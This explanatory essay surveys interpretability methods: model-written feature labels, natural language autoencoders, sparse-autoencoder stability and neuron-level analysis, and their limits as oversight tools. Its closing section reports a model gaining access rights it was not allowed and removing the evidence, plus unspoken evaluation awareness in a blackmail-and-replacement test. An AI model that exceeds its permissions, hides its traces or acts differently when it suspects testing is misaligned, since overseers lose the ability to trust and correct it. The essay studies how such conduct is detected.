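Researchers can use several explainers in case one is wrong, as Kim and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their system breaks each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and computes an agreement score. The score reaches 1 when every phrase has a counterpart in the other two models' labels. Each label also gets a detection score, a fuzzing score, and a score from a model that measures how similar the label is in meaning to the texts.

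Three experts used the system to classify all 16,384 features. Each classified between 85 and 106 by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. The researchers built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had classified by hand. Some of these were "noisy", meaning that the texts that activated them had no coherent pattern. Using automatic scores and cutoffs alone, the researchers would have accepted 58 percent of the noisy features as well explained and put only 10 percent in the right category. The experts' classifications correctly identified 67 to 87 percent of the noisy features.

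So labels often passed the scoring cutoff where a careful reader found nothing to label. The share depends on the cutoff, which the researchers had chosen for screening features, not for making final judgments. The standard of comparison also relied partly on a model, because Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers classified the reference set separately, and the researcher consulted Claude's reasons before settling on each answer.

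The explainers' agreement also influenced how one expert read the texts, an effect Hanson would have recognized. For one feature, the explainers agreed on the phrase "missing", and the expert saw that phrase before reading the texts. The expert looked for that pattern, found few matches and rejected the labels. A closer look showed that the texts contained phrases like "citation omitted", so the labels were right. The other two experts formed their own idea from the texts before looking at what the explainers agreed on, and Kim and colleagues observed no such mistakes from them.

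The study doesn't test whether labels are more often right when explainers agree. That depends on how often explainers make the same mistake. Suppose two explainers are both right about a share $c$ of features and both wrong about a share $w$, and that they give the same wrong label in a fraction $m$ of the latter cases. If they always agree when both are right, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{c}{c + wm}$$

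If explainers err independently and there are thousands of possible wrong labels, $m$ would be close to zero, and their agreement would be almost conclusive. If they share a bias, $m$ could be large, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

Nobody seems to have measured $m$ for labels, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured it for multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

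Shared errors can make agreement between two models weaker evidence that they are right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose among three wrong answers at random, they are both right on about 49 questions and give the same wrong answer on 3, so they are right 94 percent of the time when they agree. If they tend to miss the same questions, they might both be right on about 60 and both wrong on about 20. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, they are right only 83 percent of the time when they agree.

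Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. After accounting for company, architecture and size, they also found that more accurate models agreed more in their errors. In 2025, Goel and colleagues used a measure that also includes the probabilities models assign to each answer, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Replacing a weak explainer and a weak scorer with strong ones may therefore improve the labels while making the remaining errors harder for either model to catch.

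Not all of this agreement is the kind of shared bias that matters here. Some wrong answers are tempting enough that people would choose them too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are also counted as agreeing on an error. Multiple-choice questions also limit the possible wrong answers, so the 60 percent figure doesn't carry over to labels written in free-form English.

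Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had gotten wrong.

A scorer in the explain-and-score pipeline can expose a wrong category more easily than these graders can, because researchers compare its predictions with the feature's measured activity. Suppose the explainer and scorer both treat a feature as responding to legal text in general, when it responds only if the text contains a deadline. The measurements will contradict the predictions if the test includes enough legal text without deadlines. But if both models read "formal" in the same unusual sense, a label containing that word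 can predict activity well for that pair and still mislead someone who uses the word normally. Testing the label with a different scorer would reveal this. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the same scorer throughout, and in the DECODE study Llama was both an explainer and the only model that scored labels by reading them.

### Rebuilding the activation

In an NLA, the second model is the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the whole activation from a description. This might seem a stricter test of the description than a scorer's yes-or-no answer. If an activation stands for a legal deadline, a description that mentions only legal text should lead to a worse reconstruction than one that mentions the deadline, even if nobody has thought to test for that difference.

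Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. In their example, a description contains two claims, that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstruction, in which case deleting the second would make no difference. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction.

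They compare this to a police lineup. A witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick out the right person and still be wrong about what that person did. Similarly, a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does.

In the deletion experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, true claims mattered more than false ones, which could be read as an answer to this objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that related false claims also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reward depends on how close the words bring the reconstructor to the right region of activation space. True claims about a text are usually the closest, so truth and reward tend to go together even though they are different things. The experiments also didn't test any claims about what the model was doing.

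Their argument is convincing for claims about purpose, such as softening bad news. It is less convincing for categories like "legal text", which help identify an activation as well as describe it. For these, reconstruction somewhat favors the right category, as long as the reconstructor interprets words in their ordinary sense.

Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the identifying and characterizing parts of a description separately. Researchers could also edit a claim in the description and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that claim. If it does, they can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the rabbit-and-mouse experiment.

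### Private meanings

Hiskias Dingeto carried out the first half of that test in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. If $r(z)$ is the quality of the reconstruction from description $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same description with one claim $c$ changed to a false alternative, the reconstruction depends on the claim to the extent that

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

is large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, descriptions from the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations at 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims in them, the reconstruction measurably depended on only about 2 percent. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, so it relied on the general meaning of the descriptions and hardly at all on their particular facts.

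The 2 percent is a minimum, because in a separate check, a similar test detected only 28 percent of the topics known to be in the activation. Still, a high reconstruction score gives a reader very little reason to trust a specific detail.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in the blanks of a template, so the right answer for every blank was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes. For instance, a verbalizer could wrongly write "mirror" whenever the story contained a lamp, and a reconstructor trained alongside it could learn to read "mirror" as "lamp". Some of the codes appeared in claims about blanks that the target model hadn't reached yet.

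A second model caught these errors, provided it hadn't trained with the first. Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. For the blanks with private codes, the share of claims on which reconstruction depended fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't just worse. The result held when the new reconstructor had learned from differently phrased descriptions.

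This suggests a similar danger for categories. A verbalizer could use "legal text" only for deadlines, and its own reconstructor could learn that usage. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the description would mislead everyone else. An independent reconstructor should expose the problem by reconstructing poorly, unless it had learned the same usage elsewhere.

### Changing the reward

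Lek and colleagues tried to repair the reward itself. An ordinary reconstructor produces one guess, and they show that this can make useful information worthless. Suppose that an activation $H$ is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. If $u$ is the reconstructor's guess, also of length 1, and $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations compatible with description $z$, the lowest possible average error is

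$$\min_{\|u\|=1} \mathbb{E}\left[\|H-u\|^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

Without a description, the best guess is the average of the four directions, which is zero, and the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the lowest possible error is still 2. The description is true and informative, but it doesn't improve the verbalizer's score.

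In an alternative method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor gets the description along with a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and has to remove the noise. If the blurred copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to identify it as "right". The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps across many levels of noise.

They trained both versions on three open models and had a DeepSeek model check the claims in the descriptions against the source text. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

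| Target model | Ordinary NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. A judge also used them to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Its accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of response, rose slightly for Gemma and fell slightly for the other two models.

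This is an improvement, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, favors whatever helps recover the activation, and may still reward unsupported wording. The judge also saw only the text, so it could pass a description that uses a category the target model doesn't use.

### Changing the target model

Dingeto's repair leaves the reward alone and trains the target model to make chosen information easy to read. While the model learns to predict text, simple linear predictors, called heads, learn to read certain facts from its activations, and training adjusts the model to help them:

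$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}(h(\theta), y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the target model's weights and $\phi$ for the heads' weights. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second term measures how badly the heads predict the chosen facts $y$ from the activation $h$, and $w$ sets that term's importance. The method is called RECAP.

On the artificial stories, new verbalizers described the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, the private codes disappeared, and the target model became very slightly worse at predicting text.

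Dingeto then tried the method on Pythia-160M, using the presence of particular words in the preceding text as the chosen facts. When a new verbalizer reported that one of these words was present, it was right 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for an ordinary Pythia. A linear classifier trained afterward on the activations was more reliable. Given one true and one false claim by the verbalizer, it ranked the true one higher 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. So for these facts, the best check on the verbalizer was a much simpler model that used the activation directly and had no vocabulary of its own.

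The method's success depends on the choice of targets. With 512 words, the first version of the heads reached a low loss by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, and the activations became no easier to read. Dingeto fixed this by giving rare words more weight, but words that weren't on the list became no easier to read. Readable information also doesn't have to affect what the model does. When Dingeto replaced the relevant activations, Pythia's behavior barely changed.

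With RECAP, a description can express the researchers' category and still be faithful to the target model, because training has put that category into the model. If researchers choose "legal deadline" as a target, for example, a verbalizer's later report of a legal deadline may be perfectly faithful. This is useful when researchers know in advance what they need to monitor. However, RECAP can't show them which categories the model would have formed on its own, and adding it to a finished model requires further training.

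## Do different methods and models find the same categories?

RECAP builds the researchers' categories into a model. To find out which categories a model forms by itself, researchers can search it several times, with different methods or starting points, and compare the results. If features are natural kinds, independent searches should find the same ones. Joseph Priestley and Carl Wilhelm Scheele isolated oxygen independently in the 1770s, which is a good reason to think the gas was really there, even though neither had the modern concept of it.

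### Repeating the search in one network

SAE training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order and changing only the seed.

Features come out of training in no particular order, so the researchers first had to work out which feature in one SAE corresponded to which in the other. They compared directions by their cosine similarity:

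$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Paulo and Belrose compared features in two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and close to 0 for nearly all pairs of random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Each feature has one direction that the encoder uses to detect it and another that the decoder uses to rebuild the activation. For each kind of direction, an algorithm paired every feature in the first SAE with a different feature in the second to make the average similarity as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

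The two SAEs shared only 42 percent of their roughly 33,000 features. Larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 percent. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one of them.

The labels gave little indication of which features lacked a match. One unmatched feature was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Shared features scored higher on average, but someone who had trained only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt the court citation feature.

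Agreement between SAEs can also be misleading. Other researchers matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs that Google DeepMind released. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all those SAEs used the same random seed for initialization, so some of the agreement may come from the shared seed.

### Stable and unstable features

Two SAEs can show only whether a feature reappeared once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 on the same layer of GPT-2. If $X_i$ is the number of the other 95 SAEs that contain a close match for feature $i$, its estimated chance of reappearing is

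$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with relatively few in between. These results are compatible with the 42 percent figure because Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model and used a looser definition of a match. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same one.

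They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The shares depend heavily on how the SAE limits the number of active features:

| How the SAE limits active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on their total strength | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Keeps the 64 strongest | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
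| Learned threshold for each feature | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Every row used the same network, so the SAE accounts for much of the disagreement between runs. The most stable design also rebuilt the activations least accurately, so researchers can't choose a design by stability alone. More training helped only up to a point, and with the second design the unstable share leveled off at around 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

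GPT-2's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstruction and fed the result back into the model, its predictions got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features worsened the predictions far less.

The labels of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in the labels of 38.9 percent of unstable features and 11.3 percent of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of unstable labels and 32.0 percent of stable ones. Given only the label, GPT-5 could tell whether a feature was stable with 88 percent accuracy. A model-written label therefore contains some information about whether another search would find the same feature, although the detection score for the court citations didn't reveal this.

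The directions of individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of activation space, so these features are not simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe every location on the same map without sharing any directions, if one uses how far north and east it is and the other uses how far northeast and northwest.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could explain the instability by making artificial activations from 100 known features. They gave 80 of them independent directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 100 features were real by construction, so a feature that fails to reappear may still correspond to something in the network. The researchers caution that some unstable features in real models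 may have other causes.

The best evidence for the realist comes from a comparison with a GPT-2 that had random weights. Heap and colleagues had found that labels for random networks can score about as well as labels for trained ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found high detection scores for the random GPT-2. But a much smaller share of its features was stable. If the texts and the SAE's assumptions were enough to produce stable features, the random network should have had plenty of them too. So the stable features in the trained network depend on something it learned.

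All 96 SAEs, however, had the same design and were trained on the same stream of text. A different method might divide what the network learned into different categories.

### Larger SAEs and arbitrary exceptions

One way to do such a search is to change the size of an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete and unique list of features that can't be broken down any further.

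To test completeness, the researchers moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a feature the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its performance when added, so they carried information it had missed. To test whether features can be broken down, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many features turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, as a feature for French recipes might combine one for French with one for recipes.

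A realist can accept this result, since broad and narrow groupings can both be real. But it rules out treating any one SAE's features as the full list of a model's categories. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe SAE features as a useful way to divide activation space into categories that researchers can divide further.

*Feature absorption* is harder to reconcile with natural kinds. Paulo and Belrose, who credit the finding to Chanin and colleagues, describe an SAE with one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The L feature should activate on "lion", but the lion feature may stop it from doing so.

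The SAE training formula explains why this can happen. Suppose that the network represents starting with L by a direction $a$, and whatever else is distinctive about "lion" by a direction $b$. Its activation on "lion" is then $a + b$. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both of them to rebuild the activation, and pays the penalty $\lambda$ twice:

$$\text{cost} = \|(a+b) - (a+b)\|_2^2 + 2\lambda = 2\lambda$$

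If the lion feature points along $a + b$ instead, it alone can rebuild the activation, and the loss falls to $\lambda$. This never causes an error, because the word "lion" always starts with L. The L feature no longer activates on "lion", even though the network represents that word's first letter the same way as any other word's.

Absorption could be why the "sta" feature in Kim and colleagues' case study left out "state". If so, the exception would come from the SAE, and the interpreter's ordinary concept, "words starting with 'sta'", would describe the network's own category better than the SAE feature does.

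Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training makes absorption worse but makes SAEs agree more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed mostly for SAEs on another part of the network.

### Comparing different models

The convergence argument requires different models to have the same categories, and searches within one network can't show whether they do. Matching features between models is difficult because a direction in one model's activation space has no obvious counterpart in another's. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing which inputs each model represents as similar.

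One way to do this is to count shared neighbors. Researchers run the same $n$ texts through models $A$ and $B$. For each text $i$, let $N_A(i)$ be the $k$ other texts whose activations are closest to it in model $A$, and $N_B(i)$ the same for model $B$. The score is the average share of neighbors that the models have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If the two models were unrelated, the expected score would be $k/(n-1)$. With 1,001 texts and ten neighbors each, that is 0.01. A score of 0.2 would be twenty times the chance level, but eight of every ten neighbors would still differ. Huh and colleagues base their argument on agreement rising as models improve, but agreement can rise far above chance while most neighbors remain different.

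Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the full table of similarities. If $\bar{K}_A$ and $\bar{K}_B$ are the two models' tables after subtracting their averages, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar{K}_A, \bar{K}_B \rangle}{\|\bar{K}_A\|\,\|\bar{K}_B\|}$$

A high CKA score can hide a complete disagreement about one of a model's categories. Imagine 800 texts, half in French and half in English. Within each language, half are formal and half informal, and within each of those groups, half are about food. Both models separate the languages. Model $A$ also separates formal from informal texts, and model $B$ separates food from other topics. If language accounts for three times as much of the variance as the second distinction, the models get a CKA score of

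$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9$$

Models $A$ and $B$ have only one category in common. Counting shared neighbors reveals more here than CKA does. In model $A$, the 199 texts closest to a formal French recipe are the other formal French texts, while in model $B$ they are the other French texts about food. About half of the neighbors are the same, compared with a quarter by chance. Neither CKA nor the neighbor count shows which categories differ. An interpreter built from model $B$ might describe the formal French texts in model $A$ as being about food, and a CKA score of 0.9 would give no sign of the mistake.

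Two language models may genuinely agree on categories because the world has those categories, or because both models learned from the same websites. Even two random networks would probably agree to some extent, since texts that share words give any network similar inputs. A fair test would subtract that agreement first, much as Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2 to check their stable features.

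Comparing a language model with one trained only on images is a better test, because the two share no training text. But human interests still influence the images, since people decide what to photograph and take far more pictures of dogs than of soil. If both models have a clear category for dogs, the reason may be partly that dogs are a natural kind and partly that people like them.

Shared training data can be enough for labeling, as the "Scorpio" example showed. But researchers go wrong when they treat the resulting agreement as evidence that a category also describes the world accurately, or when they expect the agreement to extend to a model with different training data.

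### Neurons instead of SAE features

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that the search for features had been partly unnecessary, and they returned to neurons, which are units of the network itself. The network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so researchers don't have to choose a set of directions first, and training a sparse autoencoder with a new seed doesn't change the neurons.

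In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, and the two are counted separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. By contrast, the OpenAI labeling project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

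Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the audits preliminary and says the share varies with the cutoff below which activations are ignored and with what counts as "one thing". For example, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one thing or two.

The results also depend on how context is judged. The audits used an automated tool for this, and researchers looked more closely at neurons that seemed to have unrelated jobs. One such neuron responded to the *Titanic*. The tool used only earlier text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Such corrections can be right, but they tend to reduce the number of neurons counted as having unrelated jobs. A researcher who looks hard enough for a connection between two jobs will often find one, so neurons that seem to have a single job need to be checked just as closely.

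A famous neuron in an early image model shows why this judgment matters. It responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence that networks combine unrelated concepts in a single neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Both descriptions fit the neuron's responses to the original pictures, but the new one uses one category instead of two. Researchers could test whether this category is better or just broader by showing the model other V-shaped things, such as a flock of geese.

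The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers more systematic evidence from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers grouped each neuron's activity by the computations the neuron takes part in. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning can depend on choices about what counts as a single concept.

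Some of their tests use model-written labels directly. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which a judge model used to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the inactive passages were random text, but as the "legal text" example showed, a label that is much too broad can easily pass that test. Two other results are stronger evidence for the descriptions. Models used them to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. And when the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a judge's predictions, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. A wrong description should do poorly on that test, because the result depends on the target model's own performance.

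### Two concepts at once

Anthropic published a narrower claim in November, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could contribute one concept at one time and an unrelated concept at another, without contributing both at once. The 1 percent would be accurate, but the neuron would still have two jobs. The count also depends on who or what decides whether two concepts are unrelated, just as the 90 percent depends on what counts as one job.

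Their example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why outputs matter. The neuron promotes the word "John" both when a prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. From the inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible. A model-written description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so anyone relying on that description alone would miss what connects the two cases.

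"John" and "Scorpio" are hardly natural kinds of person, but both categories help a model predict text. A neuron can therefore have one clear function without tracking a category that exists outside text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons using model-written descriptions along with texts and output words, sometimes letting a Claude agent choose. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The descriptions were evidently good enough to find useful neurons, which doesn't require each neuron to have only one function.

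### Whether neurons settle the choice of categories

Neurons could still be one of several good ways to divide up a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. Sparsity was the reason to prefer an SAE's directions over others that reconstruct activations equally well. If neurons are equally sparse, we can't use sparsity to choose between them and SAE features.

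They may also describe different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack many features into the stream of activations that passes between layers, where space is scarce, but not into the neurons, where the overlap would cause too much interference. If so, researchers could need SAEs for the stream even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

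Results from one model may not hold for others. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction loss within 2.9 percent of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had an accurate one-line label, nobody could read that many labels to understand a single token.

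The post also found that a neuron can look specialized because of the texts it receives. In mixture-of-experts models, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, whose neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens they received. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't run this clustering check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of subnetwork depends much less on the token. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a similar problem with BERT, whose neurons seemed to have clear meanings within any one narrow collection of sentences.

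inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90 percent estimate. Its result will depend on the judge as well, so it would help to include cases with known answers. Researchers could mix the activating texts of two unrelated neurons and present them as the texts of one, alongside texts from real neurons and random directions. If the judge finds one main job in most of the mixtures, its verdict on the real neurons is worth very little.

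## What imported categories mean for oversight of AI

Researchers running a labeling study can check their judge by mixing in cases with known answers. People who use labels to decide whether an AI system is safe can rarely do this, and most of them will never see the texts that were labeled.

Developers already use model-written descriptions to oversee AI. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are common in audits before a model's release. While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs turned up cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain access rights it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. Anyone who reads the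 logs can confirm that the model removed evidence, but the claim about its purpose is harder to confirm, and the wording of that claim came from the NLA's verbalizer.

### From a wrong label to a missed problem

Suppose a coding model has a feature that is active whenever nobody will check its work. English has no common word for such work. Most of the texts that activate the feature are rough drafts and throwaway scripts, so the explainer labels it "informal drafts".

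Say that 90 percent of the activating texts are drafts, and so are 2 percent of the random texts used for comparison. A scorer that applies the label perfectly gets

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.98}{2} = 0.94$$

which is a very good score. The label misses the other 10 percent of the activating texts, and these include finished work that nobody will check, such as a change to a payment system that goes live without review. A safety auditor would care about those cases most, but they barely affect the score. Another model then summarizes thousands of labels and reports nothing concerning, since "informal drafts" sounds harmless. The person responsible reads the summary and approves the release.

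Every model in this example did its job without deception, so this failure differs from one in which a model deliberately mislabels a feature to hide something.

Errors can also make a harmless state sound alarming, as the word "deception" may have done in the description of Opus 4.6's arithmetic answer. But people usually investigate when a label is alarming and stop looking when it is reassuring. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read that NLAs reveal a model's true thoughts will treat the absence of an incriminating description as exoneration.

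Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's public summary of the research, might encourage that reading. It introduces NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself—literally", and a busy official could easily remember only that. Further down, it says that descriptions can be wrong and that the company tries to corroborate them before fully trusting them.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

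A safety test is a good guide to real use only if the model doesn't change its behavior when it suspects a test. Developers usually look for such suspicions in the model's written reasoning, so they miss any it doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that show how large this gap can be. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility on its own only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

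Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the published example, the model didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA's descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

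To measure how common this was, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A grader, also a language model, judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them. The grader therefore classifies descriptions much as the researchers do, but they could agree even if the verbalizer had produced the wrong words.

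They then changed three things that should affect how strongly the model suspects a test. The simplest was the source of the transcript. Measured awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. It reached 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The measure flagged 4 percent of transcripts (2 of 50) from real coding work inside Anthropic and under 1 percent of conversations from Claude.ai.

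Fifty transcripts are too few for a precise baseline. With 2 positives out of 50, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from half a percent to 14 percent. The SWE-bench result is well above that range, but a result of 6 percent on another evaluation would fall within it. Both flagged coding transcripts were also conversations about designing evaluations, and the measure counted that topic as a suspicion.

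The researchers also steered the model. They took the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, one with and one without a statement that it was being tested. Adding this difference raised measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness, on all six evaluations they tried.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just analyzed a sample in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

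Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they deny that these experiments show that the state is a belief about being tested. The state could instead represent how artificial a prompt looks, or the formatting typical of benchmarks, and still respond to the changes in the same way.

This objection is convincing for the rewritten prompts, since the rewriting changed their formatting. It also fits well with some of the descriptions that were counted as awareness, such as "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a well-known multiple-choice benchmark) and "Consistent with swebench task format". A student can recognize an exam-style question in a practice book without believing they are taking an exam.

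The steering results are harder to attribute to formatting, because the direction came from a statement about testing. However, the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described what they put there. Better evidence comes from three evaluations on which Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Subtracting the direction reduced both the written suspicions and the measured ones. This connects the direction to suspicions the model itself expresses, but it doesn't show that the NLA's wording is right when the model writes nothing.

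The grader may be another source of error. If it wrongly flags a share $e$ of descriptions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a transcript is

$$1 - (1 - e)^{50}$$

With $e$ at 0.6 percent, this comes to 26 percent, the entire SWE-bench result. The low rates on ordinary conversations show that the grader makes errors less often there, but it could make more on benchmarks, because the researchers found it hardest to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format. A sample of 186 descriptions is too small to measure an error rate below 1 percent.

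The measure also misses awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that 50 tokens are a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, but they also found no sign of awareness at tokens right next to the written statement. They recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested.

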